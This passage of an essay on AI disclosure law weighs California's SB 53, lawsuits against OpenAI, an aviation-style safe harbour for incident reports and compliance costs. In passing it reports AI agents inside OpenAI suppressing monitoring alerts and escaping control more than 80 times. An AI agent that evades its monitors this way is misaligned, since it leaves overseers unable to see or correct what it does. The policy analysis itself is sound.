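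### Whether lawsuits punish candour

The nonprofits rely heavily on the defendants' own words. They quote Altman's old remarks about the end of the world, Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share filing that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Boone reports that Bonta similarly cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later OpenAI research report on how hard capable models are to supervise.

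The most serious objection to the lawsuits is that they will probably lead company lawyers to advise researchers to publish less, when the public depends heavily on voluntary reports.

One reply is that Bonta's central complaint is that OpenAI told the public less than it told his office, so a company that had published all 80 incidents would not have faced that part of the case. Another is that a company cannot protect itself by staying silent if disclosure is compulsory. This second reply is sound in principle, but present law does not require companies to disclose most of these incidents.

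Aviation has a better model. American pilots who report an inadvertent mistake to a confidential system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it, but the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that report incidents promptly and fully, but not those that hide them. It should still let victims recover their losses, because Hugging Face had to pay for its repairs however honest OpenAI was afterwards.

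### Paperwork and small firms

Critics of disclosure laws say these laws reward companies that are good at writing documents. SB 53 is open to this criticism because each company writes the framework it must follow and can keep it vague. The law also accepts a system card as a transparency report, so companies that already published detailed cards had little to change.

Dropping the audit requirement weakened the law more than cutting the fine did, because without audits the state will depend mainly on whistleblowers, leaks and subpoenas to find out that a document is false. The law is still an improvement on a blog post, since a framework must cover ten specified subjects, including security, outside testing and internal use, and a false document is now illegal.

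The objection about small firms is weaker. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a single AI chip would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Newer chips lower this cost, but a company that can afford such a training run can also afford a compliance officer. A start-up that adapts somebody else's large model is not covered, because only the computing power it uses itself counts. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, though it must still report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

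A stronger version of the objection is that developers could have to comply with 50 different state laws. New York reduced that burden by following California's text. SB 53 also lets California accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever adopted, and does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Effects on conduct and trust

There is little evidence so far that the disclosure laws have changed how developers behave. In July 2026 all five American companies in the AI Safety Index had safety frameworks and the four foreign ones did not, but this is weak evidence that SB 53 works, because all five had published some version of a framework before California passed the law. Mistral had signed the EU code, which requires a framework, but had not published one. It may have given one to the Commission, where the public cannot see it.

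Direct legal pressure has a slightly better record. OpenAI told a state that was investigating it, but not the public, that there had been more than 80 incidents. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day Bonta sued, OpenAI also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. OpenAI must have been arranging this for some time, so the lawsuit cannot be the whole explanation, but the investigation had been public since September.

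No study has tested whether these laws affect trust. Few of the people Gallup polled are likely to have heard of SB 53, so the small fall in Gallup's figure between 2025 and 2026 is not evidence against the law.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that the first summary could accurately list none for a year in which OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times.
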